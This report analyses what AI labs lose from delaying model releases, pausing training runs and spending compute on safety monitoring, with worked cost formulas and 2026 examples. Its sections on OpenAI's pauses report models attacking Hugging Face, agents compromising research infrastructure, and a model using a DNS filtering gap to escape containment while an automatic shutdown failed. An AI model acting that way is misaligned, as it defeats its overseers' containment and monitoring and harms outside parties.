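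The estimate of *g* matters just as much, because the loss is proportional to it. A model that added only $200m a month would cost the lab $0.18bn if it came out a month late. An estimate that starts from revenue also depends on the contribution per dollar of revenue. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of about $13.1bn and spent about $4.5bn on computing power for paying users, according to figures Sevilla and colleagues collected. That leaves a contribution of about 66 cents per dollar, compared with 84 cents at the example lab.

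Calendar decay is closer to the truth for customers who switch easily, because a model loses most of its share to rivals' newer models. It still overstates the loss from a delay a little, because some of the rivals' progress depends on the release. Once a model is public, competitors can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers, and a delay postpones this help. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, treats helping rivals in this way as perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing a model.

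The loss is much larger if every later release slips too. Suppose the example lab releases a new model every four months, each adding $1bn a month at first, and one delay puts the whole series a month behind. The lab then loses $0.92bn on each model. If it catches up after a year, three models have been late and the total loss is about $2.8bn. If it never catches up, the losses are worth about $28bn today, discounted at 10% a year. Part of this is offset because each model has an extra month before its successor arrives. If successors cause a fifth of the decay in the revenue a model adds, the loss per model falls to about $0.75bn, and the loss if the lab never catches up falls to about $23bn.

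A delay need not push back later releases if outside testers are examining a finished model, because the lab's researchers can work on the next one in the meantime. But if the model needs repairs that use the same staff and computers as its successor, the successor will probably be late too. None of these sums includes the revenue lost from customers who leave during the delay and never come back.

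### A narrow window for recovering costs

In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against government limits on model releases in a post quoted by Willison (2026). By then the US government had placed export controls on Claude Fable, which delayed its deployment, and had restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Ball argues that frontier models are enormously expensive to train, and that developers recover a significant part of the cost in the few months after general release, before the models fall behind, competition emerges and margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore shortens this "narrow window". Ball adds that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred or so approved customers.

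Under calendar decay, a delay loses 1 − e^(−*rd*) of a model's lifetime earnings, regardless of *g*. With a half-life of four months, a one-week delay loses about 4% of those earnings and a ten-week delay about a third. A one-week delay loses nearly 6% if the half-life is 12 weeks, and a little over 2% if it is seven months. So Ball is right that a delay of a few weeks matters when customers can switch easily.

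The point about training costs is weaker. When a model is ready for release, the developer has already paid to train it, so a delay changes only future earnings. Expecting more delays could still discourage the developer from training the next model, which may be Ball's real concern. But a developer doesn't have to recover its research spending from a single model. Zhang and Zhang distinguish a particular model, which loses about 96% of its value in a year, from the know-how that the developer carries into later models. They estimate that a developer's lead in ability shrinks much more slowly, by 39–50% a year. A late release leaves most of that know-how intact as long as research continues.

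The evidence that margins are shrinking is mixed. On OpenRouter, older models lose customers to better models, and price changes explain almost none of the loss. But price competition reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600m in the third quarter of 2026, so large customers may be able to negotiate discounts that list prices don't show.

Subscriptions weaken Ball's argument further. A subscriber pays the same fee each month whichever model is available, so a delay loses money only if it makes people cancel or puts off new customers. The OpenRouter data leave out subscriptions to developers' own products, and Zhang and Zhang expect companies with long contracts to switch more slowly than the customers they studied. OpenAI's rising revenue after Gemini 3 Pro came out also suggests many subscribers don't leave as soon as a better model is available. If half of the example lab's $1bn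 a month came from customers who would wait for the release and then stay just as long, that half would follow age decay. A one-month delay would then cost about $0.48bn instead of $0.92bn.

A shortage of computing power can reduce the loss as well. The example lab earns $5.0bn a month from $0.8bn of computing power, or $6.25 per dollar. If all of this capacity is in use and the lab can't get more, any computing power for a new model has to come from the old one. If the new model uses half the capacity and earns $7 per dollar, it adds $0.3bn a month, and a one-month delay costs about $0.28bn. If it is so expensive to run that it earns less than $6.25 per dollar, the lab has no financial reason to hurry. In practice a lab can usually get some extra capacity at a high price, as Anthropic did with its short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026.

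### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. From April it shared a preview with about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) says Anthropic restricted access because the model could find security flaws in software.

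Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public* (Constantin, 2026) gives its price as $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and notes that safeguards block questions about cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) also describes guardrails against use in risky areas. In September Anthropic still limited the less restricted version, by then Mythos 5.1, to customers in its trusted access programmes.

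The public therefore waited 105 days after internal use began. For the example lab's model, a delay of that length would cost $2.6bn under calendar decay. But safety was not the only reason for the wait. *AI 162: Visions of Mythos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "very expensive" to serve and that the company was working to make it much more efficient before any general release.

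If that work would have taken two months even without any concern about safety, the restriction accounts for only the remaining month and a half, and the cost falls to $0.9bn. This is about a third of the full cost, although the month and a half is more than two fifths of the delay, because the first two months are worth the most. Any fees from the organisations with early access would reduce the cost further.

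The delay did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue, which more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, although Fable 5 was on sale for only the last three weeks of June. Revenue grew by a smaller amount in the third quarter. An earlier release might have raised the second-quarter figure further, so the delay may still have reduced revenue. But Anthropic clearly does not depend on its best model alone to cover its costs, since its revenue grew that fast while it withheld the model.

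Anthropic could also use Mythos internally throughout the delay, so its later models did not have to be delayed. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to this arrangement, arguing that a wide gap between a company's internal models and those the public can use makes it harder for society to understand AI and respond to it. It tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. That would cost the example lab far more. Delaying one model's release by a month costs $0.92bn, while delaying that model and every later one by a month costs $23bn or more.

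The government's limits on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 reduced sales just as a voluntary delay would have, but keeping a commitment would have cost the companies revenue only if they had promised to wait longer than the law required. A delayed model loses less of its value if the limits also hold back rivals' models.

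## What it is worth to release first

The formula for calendar decay assumes that a late model, once released, earns as much from then on as it would have if it had come out on time. If some customers choose a rival during the delay and stay with it, the lab also loses sales after the release, and the formula underestimates the cost of the delay.

First-mover advantage here means the part of the gain from releasing first that continues after rivals catch up. Suppose the example lab's new model is the best available for one month, and then a rival matches it. The delay formula already includes the extra revenue the lab earns that month from having a better product. But some customers who came for the better model may stay after the rival catches up, and what they pay from then on is first-mover advantage.

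### Pioneers in other markets

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the classic case for going first in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer can gain a technological lead, through experience or by winning a patent race. It can also take scarce assets before others want them and win buyers who would later find it costly to switch.

Surveys of businesses seemed to confirm that pioneers do well. In the most widely used database, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, roughly 15 percentage points more than late entrants. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, found two faults in this evidence. The database included only businesses that had survived, and businesses classified themselves, with about 52% saying they were pioneers.

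Golder and Tellis instead identified the first seller, or pioneer, in each market from books and magazines, preferring those written while the market was emerging. In 36 product categories, 47% of the pioneers had failed, and only 11% still led their market. Their average market share was 10%, or 19% excluding the failures. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. The firms that led during a market's early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, but their average share was 28% and only 8% had failed.

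The study measured market share, not profit, so a pioneer that failed may still have made good money while it had no competition. But later findings on profit are also mostly unfavorable to pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 2003 study that found being first reduced long-run profits on average. It also describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators, in which the pioneers of 2G lost their advantage in both share and profit when 3G arrived. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that pioneers do worse where buyers care most about quality and where later entrants can use better technology, both of which are true of AI models.

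These results apply only loosely to a delayed AI model. They concern firms that opened a new kind of market, often years before anyone else, whereas AI developers release competing models weeks or months apart. If a head start of several years often gave no lasting advantage, one of a few weeks probably gives little. However, pioneers struggled partly because they had to wait a long time for their markets to grow. AI developers already have plenty of customers, so a head start may be worth more to them in that respect.

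### How a lead could last

Switching costs are the most obvious reason a lead might last. If they matter, customers will keep using a model after a better one is available at the same price. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the past year, 47% of the companies had replaced the model inside a working application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. Switching usually takes weeks of engineering or more, but nearly half of the companies did it anyway.

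Some of those companies probably moved to a newer model from the same supplier. In 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that 66% of those building on AI models had upgraded with their existing supplier over the past year, 23% had not changed models and 11% had changed supplier. This suggests that customers stay with a supplier much longer than they stay with any one model.

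Many businesses can change supplier without signing a new contract, though. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind, so at least 28.6% paid both, or half of those that paid for AI. Individual applications are less flexible. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in a month.

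People who use a chatbot directly may stay with it out of habit, or because switching means leaving behind their past conversations and saved instructions. One could test this by checking whether people with long histories leave less often than similar people without them when a rival releases something better. No developer has published such a comparison. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as a "flywheel" that brings AI into workplaces, but that number doesn't measure how many of them would stay.

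For businesses, the equivalent of a chat history is the software they build around a developer's tools for running agents. In an August survey, 52 of the 75 companies using OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The samples are small, but Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in sales of model access at the time, so the best-selling model and the platform companies build on can belong to different developers. Releasing a model a month early might therefore do little to get companies to build on the developer's platform.

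A lead could also last because usage data improves the product. If so, a developer's models should improve fastest at the tasks for which it has the most users, after allowing for differences in computing power and research spending. The public evidence is thin and gives this idea little support, since ChatGPT's huge audience did not stop Google and then Anthropic from overtaking OpenAI.

Reputation among software developers would matter if they adopted a company's new model before testing it, or preferred it to a rival of equal quality and price. Menlo found that 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release. They may have trusted the company, but the model was also better. A company can also earn a good reputation without releasing first. A 2024 Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024) asked companies why they moved to a new language model, and the most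 common answer was security and safety (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). A lab that delays a model to make it safer may therefore gain some of the reputation it would have gained by releasing early.

Investors and researchers may also prefer the leader. If so, a company should get cheaper funding, or attract more researchers from rivals, soon after taking the lead. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47bn in May 2026, when OpenAI's shares were reportedly less in demand among private buyers. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cites analysts who thought that going public first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two such share sales at once. But extra money helps most when a company is short of it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised,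 so slightly easier funding would have changed little.

Finally, a developer can use its strongest model to build the next one. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If this effect is strong, the leader's advantage should widen with each generation of models. But a developer can use a model this way without selling it, so a delay that affects only the public release, like that of Mythos, need not weaken the effect.

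### Whether early users stay

The most direct evidence on AI customers comes from Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, who studied over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. For each model, they grouped users by the month in which they first used it and tracked how many were still active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions were some of the groups that arrived around a model's launch. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using the model in the fifth month, far more than among people who started later. (One of the paper's lead authors gives slightly lower figures on an investor's website: Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, puts Gemini at almost 35%.)

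The explanation in *State of AI* is that when a new model makes a task possible for the first time, customers who needed that task build their systems around the model and then have little reason to leave. People who arrive later are mostly trying things out. Consistent with this, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were not the first to do anything important, and they never had a loyal group of users.

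A simpler explanation is that the developers who try a model in its first month may be the most serious ones, with products to run and money to spend, and they might have stayed just as long if the model had come out a month later. The OpenRouter records can't distinguish between the two explanations because they show when people used a model but not why, and Aubakirova and colleagues did not compare early and late users with similar needs.

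Even taken at face value, 40% retention after five months means customers are not very loyal. If users left at a constant rate, half would be gone in just under four months, about as fast as the example lab's new model loses its earning power. A user who sends one request in the fifth month counts as retained, which makes customers look more loyal than their spending would. But a user who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model counts as lost, which makes customers look less loyal to Anthropic than they are.

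The pattern may also be out of date. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that software agents sent 79% of the marketplace's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Switching models may be easier with an agent, because it has no habits and its owner can test a new model on last week's tasks. But switching may be harder if the owner has spent weeks adjusting the agent to one model's quirks.

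### Market shares and changes of leader

If releasing first brought a lasting advantage, early leaders should keep much of their market share after they no longer have the best model. Menlo Ventures has estimated each company's share of the business market every year. The table combines the figures Willison quotes for 2023 and 2024 with those in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), its latest annual report on business AI.

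| Share of the business market for language models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | – |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | – |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

The first two rows measure a more loosely defined market share and the last two measure spending on API access to models, so small changes between the two pairs mean little. The latest figures draw on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a reason for some caution about the size of Anthropic's lead.

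OpenAI had the longest head start of any developer, yet its share of sales to businesses halved in about a year and a half, to 25% by the middle of 2025 (Tully, Das and colleagues, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, 2025). This is strong evidence against a lasting advantage in that market. It is weaker evidence that the head start was worth nothing, because business spending on AI grew about a hundredfold between 2023 and 2026, and a later start might have left OpenAI with less than 31% of a much larger market.

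Google's experience is more relevant to a short delay. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes how the lead passed from OpenAI to Google after the autumn of 2025 and to Anthropic by the spring, before OpenAI closed much of the gap with GPT-5.5. Despite its months in front, Google's share of the business market fell from 21% to 9% within a year. The lead may have helped its consumer products more, as Axios says they took users from OpenAI. Business leaders also told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any model so that they could switch.

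Anthropic's rise from 12% to 55%, which seems to be the strongest evidence for a lasting advantage, could also have come from customers who always buy the best model, because Anthropic kept releasing strong ones. The data on customer spending has the same problem. Sacra, a research firm, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. That shows how much more they wanted to buy, but gives little indication of whether they could have bought it from another company.

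Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in the third quarter of 2026, when users were unhappy with several Claude models and impressed by OpenAI's Astra. That makes the quarter a better test. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed but was still about 45% for the quarter, and Ramp's payment records don't show customers leaving in large numbers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 41% to 39% in May and by about 44% to 40% in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*. In October it led by 44.8% to 40.6%.

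So customers don't all leave within a few months of a better model appearing. But Ramp's percentages still include a business that cuts its Anthropic bill by 90%, and half of the businesses that pay for AI already pay both companies. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp customers. If a few of these moved their work, a company's revenue could fall sharply while the percentages hardly changed.

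### Adding a lead premium to the cost of a delay

The lead premium is the monetary value of the first-mover advantage a lab loses by delaying a release. To avoid counting sales twice, the delay formula should cover losses up to the model's actual release date, and the lead premium should cover only losses after that date. The premium should also exclude customers the model would win even when released late.

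Suppose that the example lab would have released its model a month before a rival's equally good one, and that a one-month delay makes them come out on the same day. Let *m* be the monthly contribution that customers won during the lead would have been providing by then, *s* the share of it that the lab could have kept only by releasing first, and *q* the monthly rate at which that advantage fades. Ignoring interest:

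*lead premium = m × s / q*

The lab's model adds $1bn a month to its contribution at first, and $0.84bn a month by the end of the first month. If half of that $0.84bn comes from new customers, *m* is $0.42bn. The other half comes from existing customers who spend more.

In the low case, only 5% of the new customers' spending depends on the lead, and the advantage halves every four months, as fast as the model's own earnings. In the high case, the lab keeps 40% of the new customers' spending, matching the share of users that the best launches on OpenRouter kept. It would have won a quarter of that 40% even with a late release, so 30% of the new customers' spending depends on the lead, and the advantage halves every year.

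| One-month delay at the example lab | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution lost before the release, $bn | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Share that depends on being first (*s*) | 5% | 30% |
| Half-life of the advantage | 4 months | 12 months |
| Lead premium, $bn | 0.12 | 2.18 |
| Total cost, $bn | 1.04 | 3.10 |

The low case fits the evidence better. Google's lead had little lasting effect in the business market, and OpenAI's much longer lead eroded within two years. The high case assumes that adopting a model early makes customers more likely to stay, which the OpenRouter study could not establish. It also assumes that half of the effect lasts for a year, even though the market leader changes every few months. The high case is more plausible for a model that does something no other model can and whose customers spend months building it into their systems.

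The high total is also too high under its own assumptions. It assumes that customers find it hard to leave a supplier, which makes it more valuable to win new ones early. But most of the example lab's existing customers would then wait for its late model too. As with subscribers, that cuts the loss before release to $0.48bn and the total to about $2.7bn.

The premium applies in full only if the delay eliminates the lab's whole lead. If the nearest rival were three months behind, the lab would still release two months ahead and win many of the same customers. If another company already had an equally good model on sale, the lab would have no lead and the premium would be zero. An analyst who doesn't know how close the rivals are can multiply the premium by the probability that the delay eliminates the lead. A probability of 50% would reduce the premium in the high case from $2.2bn to $1.1bn.

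Three other mistakes would count the same money twice. The first is adding the whole lifetime value of the customers won during the lead, because the $0.92bn already includes the roughly $0.46bn they would have paid in the first month. The second is adding a fall in the company's share price, which already reflects the profits investors expect the company to lose. The third is adding a separate premium for faster research. If a delay also keeps the lab's own researchers from using the model, later models will come out late, and that cost belongs in the estimate for a whole series of late releases.

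## The cost of pausing a training run

A pause in training usually affects a model that is not yet on sale, so the developer does not immediately lose revenue. It still has to pay most of its bills during the pause. What it loses is the value of the work its chips would have done, minus the value of whatever they do instead.

### Bills that continue during a pause

Suppose the example lab stops all its capability research, which uses $2.0bn of computing power a month. The chips it owns keep losing value whether or not anyone uses them, mostly because newer ones are faster. The lab still has to pay rent on leased chips, interest on loans and researchers' salaries. Idle chips draw less electricity, but power contracts often include a charge for reserved capacity, so the power bill falls by less than power use does.

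The lab would have owed these bills even if it had carried on training, so they are not part of the cost of the pause. Suppose a group of chips costs the lab $100m for two weeks and would have produced research worth $120m in that time. The pause costs $120m if the chips stand idle, or $30m if they do other work worth $90m, and the lab owes the $100m in both cases. A bill belongs in the calculation only if the pause reduces it, as it may with metered electricity, and the reduction counts as a saving.

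Salaries matter much less than chips. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models broke out of test environments. If each engineer costs $1m a year, which is an assumption, that is $12.5m a month, or 0.6% of the example lab's spending on computing power for capability research. (The work those engineers dropped may of course have been worth more than their pay.)

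### A formula for the cost

*pause cost = value of the affected computing power × length of the pause × (1 − redeployment share) + restart costs*

The redeployment share is the fraction of the paused computing power that the lab uses for other valuable work. Restart costs include repeating lost training and getting the systems running again.

Half a month of capability research at the example lab uses $1.0bn of computing power. If a two-week pause stops all of that research and the lab redeploys none of the computing power, the cost is about $1.0bn. If the pause stops a quarter of the research and the lab redeploys 80% of the computing power this frees, the cost is about $0.05bn. The table leaves out restart costs.

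| Share of capability research stopped for two weeks | Nothing redeployed, $bn | Half redeployed, $bn | 80% redeployed, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In these calculations, the work given to redeployed chips is worth as much as the paused training. It will usually be worth somewhat less, because the lab ranked it lower before the pause. If it is worth three quarters as much, redeploying 80% of the chips recovers 60% of the value, and the cheapest case in the table costs $0.10bn instead of $0.05bn.

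The calculations also value research at the price of the computing power it uses. This is a minimum, since the lab would not have bought the computing power if it expected to gain less from it. The real value could be several times higher, especially if stopping the research delays every later model. An analyst who can estimate the loss from stopping the research should use that estimate instead of the price of the computing power. Adding the two would count the same research twice, because the lab bought the computing power to get better models.

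A partial pause may also slow research by less than the share of chips it stops. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power. Stopping a quarter of the chips then slows research by 13%, so a two-week pause sets the lab back by a little under two days. If the lab moves 80% of those chips to equally useful capability research, the setback falls to about eight and a half hours. The square root is an assumption, but a relation of this kind seems likely because a lab that has to cut experiments will normally cut the least promising ones first.

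### What limits redeployment

The cost of a pause depends most on how the promise is worded. If the promise stops work on one model, the developer can train a different one on the same chips. If it stops all training above a certain level of ability, the developer can still use the chips for smaller experiments, safety research and serving customers. A promise to reduce the total computing power used for research would rule out the smaller experiments too. Redeploying the chips makes a pause cheap for the developer partly because capability research can continue, which also limits how much the pause slows progress.

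If engineers need three days to set up other jobs, the redeployment share for a two-week pause can't exceed 79%. For a stoppage of a few hours, it will be close to zero. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule at OpenAI under which staff must immediately pause a training run if they can't dismiss an automated alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. At the example lab, pausing a run that uses a quarter of the capability computing would cost about $0.7m an hour. If ten false alarms a month each stopped the run for three hours, the lab would lose about $21m a month.

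In a very long pause, by contrast, the lab may run out of other worthwhile uses for its chips. It would then want to stop paying for them, but its contracts may not allow that. According to press reports on Anthropic's prospectus, the company has long-term computing commitments of at least $518bn and can't cancel roughly 80% of them. (The $895bn given earlier is the total for leases and purchase commitments together.) The commitments it can't cancel total more than $410bn, about six years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

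Suppose the example lab can cancel a fifth of its research capacity at a month's notice. Cancelling saves nothing in a two-week pause, but in a six-month pause of all capability research it saves $0.4bn in each of the last five months, or $2.0bn out of $12bn. The lab can only look for other uses for the remaining capacity or, if its contracts permit, try to rent the chips to somebody else.

Whether the chips suit other work is partly a technical question. Gan notes that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. That suggests a high redeployment share. But Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. A prospectus has to list risks, so the warning doesn't show that the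 problem is large. Gan runs the model once assuming that freed research capacity can serve customers immediately and once assuming that none of it can.

The cost of a pause depends partly on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning spends much of its computing power generating answers, which is also what serving customers requires. Chips paused during reinforcement learning should therefore be easier to switch to serving customers than chips in a cluster built to train a new model from scratch, where a very fast network between the chips is part of the expense.

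Customers also have to want the capacity, and in September 2026 they evidently did. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to keep enough capacity for existing ones. According to Anthropic's prospectus, demand for computing power has historically exceeded supply.

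This can make a pause look profitable. If the example lab paused a quarter of its capability research for two weeks and those chips earned its usual $6.25 of revenue per dollar of computing power, it would take in $1.6bn, while the formula values the research at only $0.25bn. But the lab could have moved those chips to customers without a pause, and chose not to. Either additional customers would bring in much less than $6.25 per dollar, or the lab thinks its research is worth much more than it costs. If the second is true, the table above understates the cost of a pause severalfold.

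### OpenAI's pause of July and August 2026

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 came in stages. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it also shut down the container service, which provides the isolated workspaces models use in training. It restored the service with many more restrictions, and computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

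The two-week halt to reinforcement learning took place during this period. Some other research resumed under the new controls. Astra-class models also kept running to some extent, but from 20 July to 6 August most of the computing power for their reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test the safety and security improvements.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because it might be rated "Critical". Many Astra jobs then had to wait for engineers to move them, and safety and alignment jobs went first. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

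The pause's effect on later releases is unclear. 刘 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect releases further off. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release, but did not say by how many days. The large run that restarted on 28 August, six days before Astra's release, was for future versions, so any delay from pausing it would have affected releases after Astra.

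*Research acceleration* contains the best public evidence on the share of freed computing power that is redeployed. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total in use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also says that researchers reported finding other uses for computing power they could no longer devote to restricted work.

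If the example lab redeployed 85% of a quarter of its capability research, a two-week pause would cost it just under $0.04bn. The 85% is uncertain for several reasons. It covers a single week after the new restrictions on Astra, not the two-week pause itself. Reinforcement learning as a whole had dropped sharply in the earlier weeks, so the share redeployed within it must have been much lower then, although some of the chips may have gone to other work. In the week of 7 August, teams were also still recovering from the July shutdown. Some of the growth in work on other models might have happened without the restrictions, in which case the true share was below 85%.

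The share could instead be too low, because the analysis leaves out any chips that moved from reinforcement learning to customers or to other research. The figures also show only where OpenAI allocated chips, not how useful the work was. The restrictions stopped work on OpenAI's most capable model, and an extra experiment on an older model was probably less useful.

### The pause of 20 September to 1 October

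The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

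OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal use of them with tools. Beijing Business Today reports that the pause did not affect ChatGPT or the API for outside developers. OpenAI made checking its fixes and completing further adversarial testing conditions for resuming, and told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The public learned this about three weeks later. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that by then OpenAI had resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training.

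Redeployment was probably harder than in August, when the restrictions applied mainly to Astra and researchers could still train other models. This pause covered all of the most capable models and included evaluations. It also kept researchers from using those models for their other work. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at API prices, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a person. Researchers could presumably use less capable models during the pause, but their other projects may still have slowed.

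The formula can miss this kind of loss because it covers only the chips that the pause affects directly. Suppose the example lab stopped half of its capability research for 11 days and the other half became 10% less productive. Stopping the first half would cost $360m if the lab redeployed none of that half's chips, and the lower productivity in the other half would add about $36m.

OpenAI also had to pay a restart cost, because it abandoned the run in which the model had got around the filter and planned a new one with more alignment training. Abandoning a run can cost much more than pausing it. If the example lab had spent a quarter of its capability computing on a run for six weeks before scrapping it, repeating the work would cost $0.75bn, compared with $0.18bn for leaving the same chips idle for 11 days. OpenAI has not revealed how long its run lasted or how much of the work it could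 reuse. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company may also have had commercial reasons for its decision.

### Figures missing for an estimate

To estimate what either pause cost, an outsider would need to know how many chips it affected, what they were used for instead, how much training OpenAI had to repeat and how many days the pause delayed later models. OpenAI's accounts of the two pauses include none of these figures except the 85% for one week in August. An outsider can still estimate the cost for each $1bn a month of affected computing power. At that rate, the 11 days of the September pause are worth about $0.36bn. The pause would have cost about $54m if OpenAI redeployed 85% of that computing power, $180m if it redeployed half and $360m if it redeployed none, plus the cost of the restart.

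Even a good estimate of a pause's total cost would not show how much of it the commitment caused. OpenAI says the summer pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. But it would probably have secured its research clusters after the attack on Hugging Face even if it had made no such commitment. According to Beijing Business Today, Anthropic stopped non-essential training after its own models escaped, even though it no longer promises to pause. 刘 reports that some people online wondered whether AI companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. A lab that pauses a failing run gives up very little, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that pause from one made for safety.

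## Computing power used for safety research, testing and monitoring

A promise to use computing power for safety research, testing models for dangerous abilities or monitoring what they do can cost money every month, while a promise to pause costs nothing until something triggers the pause.

Developers use their chips to serve customers, do capability research (training better models and finding better methods) and work on safety. When every chip is in use, a developer that wants more for safety has to take them from customers or capability research.

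### What an hour on a chip is worth

A lab pays the rental price for a chip-hour, but the opportunity cost is what it would have gained from the best alternative use. The two are equal if the lab can rent enough extra chips at the usual price to replace any it moves to safety work. If no more chips are available, the opportunity cost can be several times the rental price.

Suppose the example lab starts monitoring capability research that uses $0.8bn of computing power a month, and the monitoring needs 20% extra computing power on top of that. This $0.8bn is part of the $2.0bn for capability research and equals the amount that serves customers only by coincidence. At the rental price, monitoring costs $0.16bn a month. But if customers are waiting for capacity, the lab could have sold them the computing power used for monitoring. The lab earns an average of $6.25 in revenue per dollar of computing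 power that serves customers, so it forgoes up to $1.0bn a month. It pays for the chips either way, so an analyst should not add the $0.16bn to the forgone revenue.

The $1.0bn is probably too high, because it is based on the revenue from an average customer, and the lab would have to cut its prices or take on less profitable work to sell more capacity. How much this matters depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, revenue rises with the square root of the computing power sold. Taking $0.16bn of computing power away from customers, a fifth of what they have, would then reduce revenue by 10.6%, or $0.53bn a month. Gan uses the same square root to value what customers get, so the last unit of their computing power is worth half as much as the average unit.

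Demand may be less elastic than that. Gan cites estimates that put the short-run elasticity for language-model tokens just above one. At 1.1, the lab could raise prices without losing much revenue, so giving up the same capacity would cost it only $0.10bn. That is less than the chips cost to rent, so the lab would do better to use them for research. The opportunity cost would then be the value of that research.

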